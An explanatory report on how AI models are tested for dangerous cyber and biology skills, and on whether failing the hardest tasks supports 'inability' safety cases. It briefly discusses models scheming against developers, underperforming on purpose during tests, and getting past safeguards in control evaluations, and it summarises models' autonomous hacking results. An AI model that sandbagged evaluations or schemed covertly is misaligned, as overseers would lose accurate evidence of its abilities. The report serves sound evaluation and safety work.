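# What failure on the hardest tasks reveals about an AI model's dangerous skills

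## How dangerous skills are tested, and what failing the hardest tasks is meant to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network, helping someone grow a pathogen, or copying itself onto other computers without permission. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and so do some governments. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, does this work. Its stated purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and it studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers also use specialist firms such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills for OpenAI and Anthropic.

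These testers look for dangerous skills, which are narrower than general ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines a skill as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a believable path to harm. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't provide centrifuges, for example, but it might help a state that already has some. The danger therefore depends on who is using the model and what they lack.

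Test results matter because developers have written them into their own rules. A capability threshold is a level of skill at which those rules call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, include a High level and a Critical level above it. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Hardened systems have extra defences and have had easy weaknesses removed.

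OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows how a company acts on a threshold in practice. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. Before determining whether it had, the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Within a month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reported that GPT-6 Astra did meet the threshold.

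### One test run

The easiest hacking test to understand is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string called the flag. The tester sets up an isolated target computer, puts the flag where only a successful attack can reach it, and gives the model written instructions.

A language model on its own only produces text, so the tester places it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The tools are typically a command line and a Python interpreter. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and decides what to try next. A hard task can take a very large number of these turns. When the record of turns grows too long for the model to take in at once, some scaffolds replace the older part with a summary the model wrote.

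The run ends when the model submits the right flag or uses up its token budget. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, including its intermediate reasoning, and serves as a measure of computing effort. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that AISI's recent cyber tests allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a CTF and up to 100 million for each attempt on a whole simulated network.

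A program checks the string submitted in a CTF and scores the attempt as a success or a failure, so no human judge is needed. In the AISI tests, the model received feedback on whether it had finished the task, but not on how close it had come. It could keep trying if it had not finished.

The same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. AISI made five attempts per task in the CTF suite that McFadyen and colleagues analysed. Testers can then report the average success rate or the number of tasks solved at least once, and the two can differ widely. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but solved nine of the ten at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The number solved at least once is more relevant if an attacker can retry unnoticed, while the average is more relevant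 if the attacker gets a single chance.

Testers usually switch the model's safeguards off, because a refusal looks like a failure in the score. OpenAI ran into this problem with 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge in biology. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's true level of knowledge lies somewhere between those figures, so it could be above or below the expert baseline.

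### The kinds of test

Cyber testing began with multiple-choice questions, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. These are quick and easy to mark, but they measure what a model knows about hacking, not whether it can hack. Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) came next, some from human hacking competitions. AISI sorts its own CTFs into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically require more than ten years.

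No model could complete an expert-level CTF task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But even an expert-level CTF tests a specific skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion requires combining many skills.

In an exploit benchmark, the tester gives the model a known flaw in a real program and asks for an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. Two of the benchmarks that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra treat partial progress differently. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each of 16 checkpoints per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives credit only for a complete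 exploit. A model that got halfway through every task would therefore earn a respectable score on ExploitBench but zero on ExploitGym.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attack needs many linked steps. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. The average alone doesn't show that the model sometimes took over the whole network.

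Biology tests use written questions scored against PhD scientists, exercises in writing or troubleshooting a lab procedure, and predictions that testers check against unpublished experimental data. AISI's RepliBench breaks self-replication into simplified tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider.

### The ladder and the inference

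AISI's four CTF levels form a difficulty ladder, a set of test tasks ordered from easy to hard. A ceiling failure occurs when a model solves some of the easier tasks on a ladder but none of the hardest. This differs from failing every task, which might only mean that the scaffold was broken or that the model refused to take part.

FrontierCyber, a suite of challenges from Irregular, provides a recent example of failure on the hardest tasks. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Irregular groups them by predicted difficulty. The group predicted to be hardest, Elite, has seven.

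| Rung | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges in all, against 34 for its predecessor, and neither model solved anything on the Elite rung. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Someone who wanted reassurance could build on the second half of that conclusion as follows:

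1. The model fails the hardest tasks.
2. The hardest tasks stand for the dangerous skill.
3. So the model lacks the dangerous skill.

If a model cannot do the harm, it matters much less whether its safeguards hold. Developers have based safety claims on this idea, calling them inability arguments. These arguments rely on the observation that the model failed the hardest tasks in a limited number of runs under one set of conditions. They also assume that those tasks represent the dangerous skill, which is a judgement the test's designer may never have made explicitly.

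OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical despite its score of zero out of seven on Irregular's challenges, partly because of tests by OpenAI's own experts. They had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened, and gave it no expert advice. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It broke into a build of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the normal protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It compromised the operating system within 12 hours. The results from Irregular and from OpenAI's experts are part of the same evaluation, and they can both be right because Irregular's challenges had different targets and a different set-up.

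### Where the inference can break

Failing the hardest task may not show that a model lacks the skill the task was meant to test. Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, an AISI range built around operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial plants. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, and AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems.

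The difficulty levels may also be in the wrong order. Both models in the table did better on Hard than on Medium. GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point gap could easily be chance, but GPT-6 Astra's nine-point gap hints that Irregular's predictions did not quite match how difficult the tasks were for the model. If the middle levels are out of order, the top level could be too, and a zero there would then be weaker evidence of the limit of the model's ability.

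A model's score also depends on how many attempts and tokens the testers allow. A model that succeeds one time in ten will, more often than not, fail five times in a row. It may also run out of tokens on a task it could have finished. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, including cyber ones, and that newer models used the extra tokens to solve harder tasks. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. A low score under a tight budget may therefore reflect the budget as much as the model's ability.

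Even a sound test result can soon stop reflecting what the newest models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, while two later OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

A test may also differ from a real attack. A tester chooses the target in advance, often a well-defended one, while a criminal can try thousands of organisations and attack the weakest. Failure against the chosen target is therefore weak evidence about the others. In other ways, a test can be easier than a real attack. The ranges on which AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms, so succeeding there was easier than succeeding against many real companies.

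A high score can also overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and used it to gain full control. This takes some skill, but it would help less against software whose known flaws have already been fixed.

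In biology, AISI found that non-experts who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than without it, and uplift in laboratory work is a closer measure of harm than uplift in writing procedures. CSIS cites AISI's finding alongside a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage task. A trial of that size doesn't rule out a modest effect, and AISI also reports internal studies in which novices with access to a model succeeded at hard laboratory work.

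## State the safety claim and find the task it depends on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes arguments that a safety case for an AI model could use, including inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. An inability argument must show that the model could not do the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A control argument relies on safeguards to stop the harm, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the model would not do the harm even if it could.

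Anyone who uses capability tests to show that a model is safe is implicitly making an inability argument, as AISI points out in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. That page summarises *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper that AISI produced with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper sets out in full an inability argument about hacking. Its model is hypothetical and it reports no test results, but it lays out every step between a test score and the conclusion that a model is safe, so that a critic can look for the weakest one.

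### From the claim to a test score

The overall claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test this claim directly, so Goemans and colleagues break it into narrower claims until they reach some that a test score can support.

The first step is to separate conventional attacks, which use known techniques, from novel ones. Test results support only the claim about conventional attacks, because testers cannot write a task for an attack that nobody has thought of. The developer has to watch for novel attacks after release and be ready to take the model offline quickly.

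The developer then lists risk models, each combining an actor, a means of attack and a target. In the paper's worked example, the actor is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The means is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. The paper ranks actors in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. Under the template, uplift counts only when the model lets someone perform like a member of a higher tier. In this example, the developer has to show that the model would not let the data analyst perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.

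Testers can't try a model's attacks on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe to run and where success correlates with success at real attacks. Goemans and colleagues choose two sets of CTFs, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, and give each a threshold score that the model must stay below. Setting the threshold requires knowing how well people in each tier do without the model. Suppose that non-experts with an internet connection solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%. A model that solves 8% on its own would probably be of little use to non-experts, but one that solves 45% may help them.

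The last step is to choose the evaluation settings. Testers can have the model work alone, let a person step in to help it, or compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't. One setting may not be enough, because an attacker who can program might build an agent on top of the model, and the agent might do better than the attacker could by chatting with the model. The developer also has to show that the testers brought out the model's full ability because, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes, failing a task doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

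Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons why a step might fail even though the evidence for it looks good.

| Step | What has to be true | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks | The developer would notice one and respond in time | The harm comes too fast, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable model |
| Claim to risk models | The list includes the easiest route to serious harm | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
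| Risk models to proxy tasks | A model that fails the tasks can't help with the real attack | The developer picks tasks the model is bad at, or skills combine in ways that separate scores miss |
| Proxy tasks to test score | The testers brought out the model's full ability | Attackers have better tools or private training data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

### The easiest route to harm

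Goemans and colleagues require tests of at least the "easiest" risk models, those in which the least sophisticated skills would be enough to cause harm. They argue that an AI model that can't manage these is unlikely to be of high concern in any others. The developer then doesn't have to work through every combination of actor, means and target, which could take years.

A model that could carry out a difficult attack could also carry out an easy one. This model can't carry out the easy one, so it can't carry out the difficult one either. The same reasoning applies to every harder task but not to easier ones, so a model that fails the hardest task may still be able to do the others.

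According to the Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), threat modelling typically starts with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. This is compatible with Goemans and colleagues' approach if the developer then looks for the way of reaching each outcome that takes the least skill. But if a test designer uses the most impressive attack as the task, a dangerous model could still fail it.

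A reported failure is reassuring if every dangerous model would have to pass that task, which makes the task necessary for danger. A task is sufficient for danger if only a dangerous model could pass it. The hardest tasks on a ladder tend to be close to sufficient but far from necessary.

### How much a failure should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. It says how to revise a probability after new evidence:

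P(dangerous | fail) = P(fail | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P(fail)

The vertical bar means "given". In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 models are dangerous and 700 are harmless, so a randomly chosen model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. All of them attempt a very hard task, which 60% of the dangerous models and 98% of the harmless ones fail. That is 180 dangerous models and 686 harmless ones, so 21% of the 866 models that failed are dangerous. Failing the task lowers the estimate by only nine points, because most dangerous models fail it too.

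Suppose the same 1,000 models take an easy task that almost any dangerous model would have to pass. Only 5% of the dangerous models fail it, compared with 70% of the harmless ones. That means 15 dangerous models and 490 harmless ones fail, so the chance that a failing model is dangerous drops to 3%.

| Task | Dangerous models that fail | Harmless models that fail | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a success |
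|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 60% | 98% | 21% | 90% |
| Easy but necessary | 5% | 70% | 3% | 58% |

The last column shows that success on the hardest task is close to proof of danger, while success on the easy one is weak evidence. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay from 2024, criticized the biology tests then in use because failing them suggested that a model was safe, but passing them did little to show that it was dangerous. The essay called for tests that would justify costly action if a model passed. One proposal was a trial in which non-experts, each with $50,000 and access to a laboratory, would try to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with an AI mentor. Such a trial is designed to prove danger and would be a poor choice for proving safety, since a model might fall short of it and still help people who already have some laboratory training.

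A model with a ceiling failure also passes some easier tasks, and those successes count as evidence too. Suppose a model fails the hardest task but passes one of medium difficulty, which 80% of dangerous models and only 20% of harmless ones pass. Among the models that failed the hardest task, 144 of the 180 dangerous ones and about 137 of the 686 harmless ones would pass the medium one. The chance that this model is dangerous is therefore 51%, up from 30% before either test, even though it failed the hardest task. This calculation assumes that within each group, success on one task is unrelated to success on the other. Real hacking tasks share skills, so the true shift could be larger or smaller, but a report that mentions only the failure on the hardest task leaves out evidence that the model is dangerous.

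The starting estimate matters too. After the model fails the hardest task, a developer could truthfully report a 79% chance that it is harmless, but the chance was already 70% before the test. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend judging evidence by how far it moves the probability, since a high final figure may owe little to the test. In this example, failing the hardest task raises the probability that the model is harmless by nine points, while failing the necessary task raises it by 27.

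### Whether skills come in a fixed order

This reasoning assumes that a model capable of the difficult attack could also do the easy task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this is not a safe assumption because skills need not emerge in a predictable order. They are mainly concerned with forecasting, where developers hope to see milder "precursor" skills before dangerous ones, but the same objection applies to a model that already exists. If 30% of dangerous models failed the easy task in the example above, rather than 5%, the chance that a model that failed it was dangerous would be 16% rather than 3%. Failing the easy task would then be only a little more reassuring than failing the hardest one.

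Some recent evidence favours a common order across models. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) describes experiments that damaged language models and recorded which abilities failed first. The order was very similar from model to model, with a median correlation of 0.946. In six of seven models, how securely the undamaged model had held its answers predicted the order better than its accuracy did, so the order was not simply from hard to easy. The experiments measured the loss of skills, and models may not acquire skills in the reverse order.

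How hard a task is for people is a looser guide to how hard it is for models. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave children and AI models six kinds of cognitive task, and the kinds that were harder for children were generally harder for the models too. Within each kind, though, the difficulty of a question for children was only weakly related to its difficulty for models. For example, children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the items that people found easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgements had got wrong.

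Models also differ from one another. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten models on visual reasoning and shows their answers to five questions. The two hardest were each solved by a single model, and neither model was among the leaders; one ranked seventh overall. A lower-ranked model can therefore solve a question that the leaders miss, though five questions chosen as illustrations can't show how often this happens.

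None of these studies tested hacking, but together they suggest that the order is fairly dependable for broad groups of tasks but not for single ones. A developer who wants to rely on the easiest route should therefore test it with many varied tasks, and should not assume that what is easy for a person is easy for a model.

Goemans and colleagues raise another problem that would remain even if the order were perfect. They define uplift as a rise in skill, but a model could also let attackers work on a larger scale or strike more often without making them more skilled. A criminal who already knows how to break into small businesses gains a great deal from software that does it a thousand times a day. A test that checks only whether the model lifts people to a higher tier would miss this. Goemans and colleagues also left out models that act on their own, which they considered speculative in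 2024. They call uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge".

### Criticism since 2025

The most detailed public test of an inability argument concerns a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Gemini did badly on tests of both, so DeepMind concluded that it could not cause such harm.

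*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases of severe harm without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. These cases show that someone with privileged access can cause enormous damage with a single change before anyone reacts, although both were accidents and so don't show that a scheming model would get away with sabotage. A model with that kind of access may not need top-level stealth to cause severe harm, in which case its failure on a stealth test would be much less reassuring.

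The reviewers also used the reasoning behind Bayes' rule, asking whether the failures were more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini could not reliably do these particular tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the skills in real use. The evidence was limited partly because nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to realise that it had to change a configuration file. A model that misses this once will probably miss it again, so nine such failures are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones. The reviewers declined to publish probabilities because they thought them too subjective. They praised DeepMind's openness and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field.

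*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening one step, the link between proxy tasks and real ones, by measuring how similar tasks are. Researchers would have to show that results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks, for instance by accounting for more than a quarter of the variation in them, before applying the proxy to less similar tasks. That is a low threshold, since it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, but it would at least replace an expert's opinion with a measurement.

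Goemans and colleagues had admitted that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggested attaching probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on a small fragment of the template whose seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component (0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95). They doubted that anyone could be that confident about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument has no alternative support if one fails. Several different lines of evidence for the same claim could make the target easier to reach.

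Developers have often not explained how a score supports their safety claim. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found that OpenAI had ruled out dangerous hacking skills partly because its models did not do well enough on professional-level CTFs. One of those models had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI had not said what score would have been high enough to worry about. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether a result counts as a failure.

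Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong for weak models but poor at scaling, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous skills. Around the start of 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that these arguments would fail within a year. In biology, they largely did. Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all stopped claiming that their strongest models lacked dangerous biology skills and now relied on safeguards to keep extremists from using those skills.

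Defenders of the approach accept much of this. AISI wrote in 2024 that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the danger threshold, and it recommended the template only for models well below that threshold. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who deny that tests can set an upper limit on what a model can do, allow that tests could in principle rule out misuse by people. The testers would have to be better than any attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, perhaps by using versions that have no safety training and are unavailable to attackers. Barnett and Thiergart considered the tests of 2024 far from good enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concluded that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful skill.

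AISI also expects arguments about safeguards to keep relying on claims of inability. In Clymer and colleagues' version of the control argument, testers leave the safeguards on and design tasks to show whether the model, or someone using it, can get past them. If every attempt fails, the developer concludes that the safeguards would hold in the real world. That conclusion again depends on whether a successful attacker would have to pass those tasks or could find an easier way past the safeguards.

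## Order the tasks by difficulty

A model's failure on the tasks ranked hardest is informative only if those tasks are harder than the rest. Test designers can rank tasks by timing people on them, asking experts, checking hacking competition results, scoring each task's features, or seeing which tasks models fail. Each method measures something slightly different, and all have the least data on the hardest tasks.

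### Timing people

Much of the work on human time comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours. They collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and averaged the times of the successful ones. They used researchers' estimates for the 21 tasks that had no timings.

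The number of hours people need to complete a task is a measure of difficulty that readers can understand without knowing the task, and it doesn't depend on how any model performed. But it does depend on which people are timed. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve some of METR's own coding problems as the programmers who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better, perhaps because a model also starts without knowing the code. In hacking, the closest equivalent to these contractors would be a skilled attacker who has never seen the target.

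Leaving out failed attempts can also distort the time estimates. In METR's two suites of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. If the people who finish a task tend to be the quickest, averaging only their times makes the task look shorter than it is for a typical professional, probably most of all for hard tasks.

Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost upwards of a million dollars. Many designers therefore estimate times instead. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) ranks tasks from five datasets, mostly by times estimated with an AI model's help. Peters, a software engineer, relied on the model more as the tasks grew longer and more complex,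 so the estimates for the hardest tasks are the least certain.

### Competition results

Hacking competitions record how long human teams take to solve tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) ranks 40 tasks from four competitions by first-solve time, which is how long the first team took to solve each one. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The ranking closely matched the results of 2024's models. Without hints, the models had some success on 73% of the tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes, and none on tasks with longer times. The set-up may have sharpened that boundary, since a model had only 15 turns per task and its scaffold kept only the last three in memory.

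First-solve time reflects the fastest team, not a typical expert. Peters, who used Cybench's times to anchor other estimates, found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% chance of solving a six-minute hacking task. METR's figure for software tasks was about ten times as long, and Peters thought the speed of elite teams could explain much of the gap.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* lists other problems with first-solve times. Teams choose which task to start with, so a task may go unsolved for hours because nobody has tried it. The clock also keeps running while a team's program works through a long computation. Competitions attract teams of different skill, so times from different competitions are hard to compare. A newly written task has no first-solve time until someone holds a competition.

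### Expert judgement

AISI's four levels rank tasks by the experience they require and use the same terms as the safety case template, which makes it easy to connect a test result to a risk model. But the levels are not precisely defined. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes apprentice tasks as needing roughly one to three years of experience, whereas AISI had earlier described them as needing less than one. The experience a task requires also differs from the time it takes, since a task might need ten years of experience but only an hour of work.

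Irregular's SOLVE breaks the judgement of difficulty into parts. Someone who knows the solution scores how hard it is to understand the code, find the flaw and write the exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the task requires. A formula combines these into a score from 0 to 10 that stays close to the score of the hardest part. Irregular calls scores below 4 easy and scores of 9 or more expert.

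Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF, an Australian competition. SOLVE's scores matched the number of teams that had solved each challenge about as well as they matched the challenge writers' labels, such as "easy" or "hard". Unlike those labels, SOLVE shows where the difficulty lies and allows comparisons between challenges from different sources. But it is still subjective, and nobody can use it to score a task whose flaw is still unknown. This is a serious gap when ranking the hardest tasks, because OpenAI's Critical level involves finding such flaws.

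For attacks with many steps, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds skills such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, and scores each step separately. Under its formula, ten easy steps that each score 3.0 combine into a medium task that scores about 5.3. The formula can then add up to two points for planning.

### Difficulty from models' own results

SOLVE measures how hard tasks are for people, and Irregular doubts that this will always match how hard they are for models. The alternative is to infer difficulty from which models solve which tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) did this with a statistical model, then converted the result into human time using METR's tasks as a reference. This takes little extra work once the test results exist, but it doesn't work for tasks that no model has solved, which are often the ones involved in a ceiling failure. The results show that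 such a task is harder than the others but not by how much, so *BRIDGE* left unsolved Cybench tasks out of its analysis.

Task descriptions don't predict difficulty well enough to replace testing. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) used descriptions and other information available before a test to predict how difficult 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks would be for models. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 (1 would be a perfect match), and it fell to 0.23 on benchmarks not used to build the predictor.

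The table shows how closely some of the other measures agree. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

| Measures | Tasks | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Human time and models' average success (Kwa and colleagues) | METR's software tasks | about 0.8 |
| Human time and difficulty inferred from models' results (Liu and colleagues) | METR's software tasks | 0.81 |
| First-solve time and human time inferred from models' results (Liu and colleagues) | Cybench tasks that some model solved | 0.45 |
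| SOLVE score and number of teams that solved the task (Irregular) | 16 DownUnderCTF challenges | 0.83 |
| SOLVE score and first-solve time (Irregular) | 16 DownUnderCTF challenges | 0.72 |

Human time looks like a good predictor of model success, but the top two rows use the same tasks, so they don't confirm it independently. Those tasks range from seconds to more than a day. Almost any sensible measure would separate a one-second task from a one-day task, so a high R² over that range is weak evidence about whether an eight-hour task is easier than a 12-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of equal human length varied widely in difficulty for models. Only the Cybench row compares human times with models' results on hacking, and it shows the weakest agreement.

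### AISI's narrow cyber suite

AISI combines several of these methods in its narrow cyber suite, a set of 96 self-contained hacking tasks. It uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models: 18 at the technical non-expert level, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert. AISI also records how long each task takes a human. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, up to a maximum of 12, and AISI has few human timings for them.

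Six tasks are too few to locate a ceiling. Suppose a model can solve 30% of all hacking tasks of that length. If the tester chose six at random, the model would fail all of them about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), and the tester would record a ceiling failure. Rerunning the same six tasks would give a more precise estimate of the model's performance on them, but not of its performance on other tasks of that length.

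In 2026 AISI had the opposite problem, because the best models solved nearly every task. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. These results showed that the models could handle tasks of up to 12 hours in AISI's suite, but not where their ability ended. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models, given 50 million tokens per task, have an 80% chance of completing a task of roughly 14 hours. That is longer than any task AISI had described, so the estimate extends a fitted curve beyond the data.

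The longest tasks may not be the hardest for a model. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, compared with 100% on the six longest. The comparison is rough because AISI tested more than one version of the model, but ranking tasks by experience could well put different ones at the top than ranking them by time.

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR also needed to build longer ones as models improved.

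### Whether solving a hard task means solving the easier ones

The safety inference assumes that a model that can solve a hard task can also solve every easier one. Social scientists call this strict order a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman. Three tasks allow eight combinations of success and failure, but only four can occur on a Guttman scale: a model solves nothing, only the easy task, the easy and medium tasks, or all three. On such a scale, the hardest task a model solves determines its results on all the others.

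Hacking tasks can't fit this pattern exactly, because a model's results vary from run to run. A more realistic requirement is that each model's success rate falls with each level of difficulty. But AISI reports that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and have no trouble with others that people find hard.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, suggests how common such mismatches can be. It counts a task as hard for people if it takes a skilled user more than two hours, and as hard for models if five models averaged less than 30% of the available marks. Of the tasks hard for people, 76% were also hard for models. But so were 44% of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour, partly because those tasks relied heavily on perception and interaction. Hacking through a command line relies less on these, so the mismatch there may be smaller.

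AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. On a Guttman scale, a more capable model would solve everything its predecessor solved and more. AISI's figure comes from a brief note ahead of a fuller analysis. The note doesn't give the size of the drops, and chance could explain some of them. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. This suggests that the order of difficulty is largely the same across models, but the correlation doesn't measure how often models depart from that order, because a strong model and a weak one would get different results even on a perfect scale.

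A tight token budget can make a model's results follow the order of difficulty more closely than its skills do. AISI found that tasks that take people longer also require more tokens from models, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The model then succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones, even if it has the skill for both. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by the firm Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks half the time with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5-hour tasks half the time with ten million.

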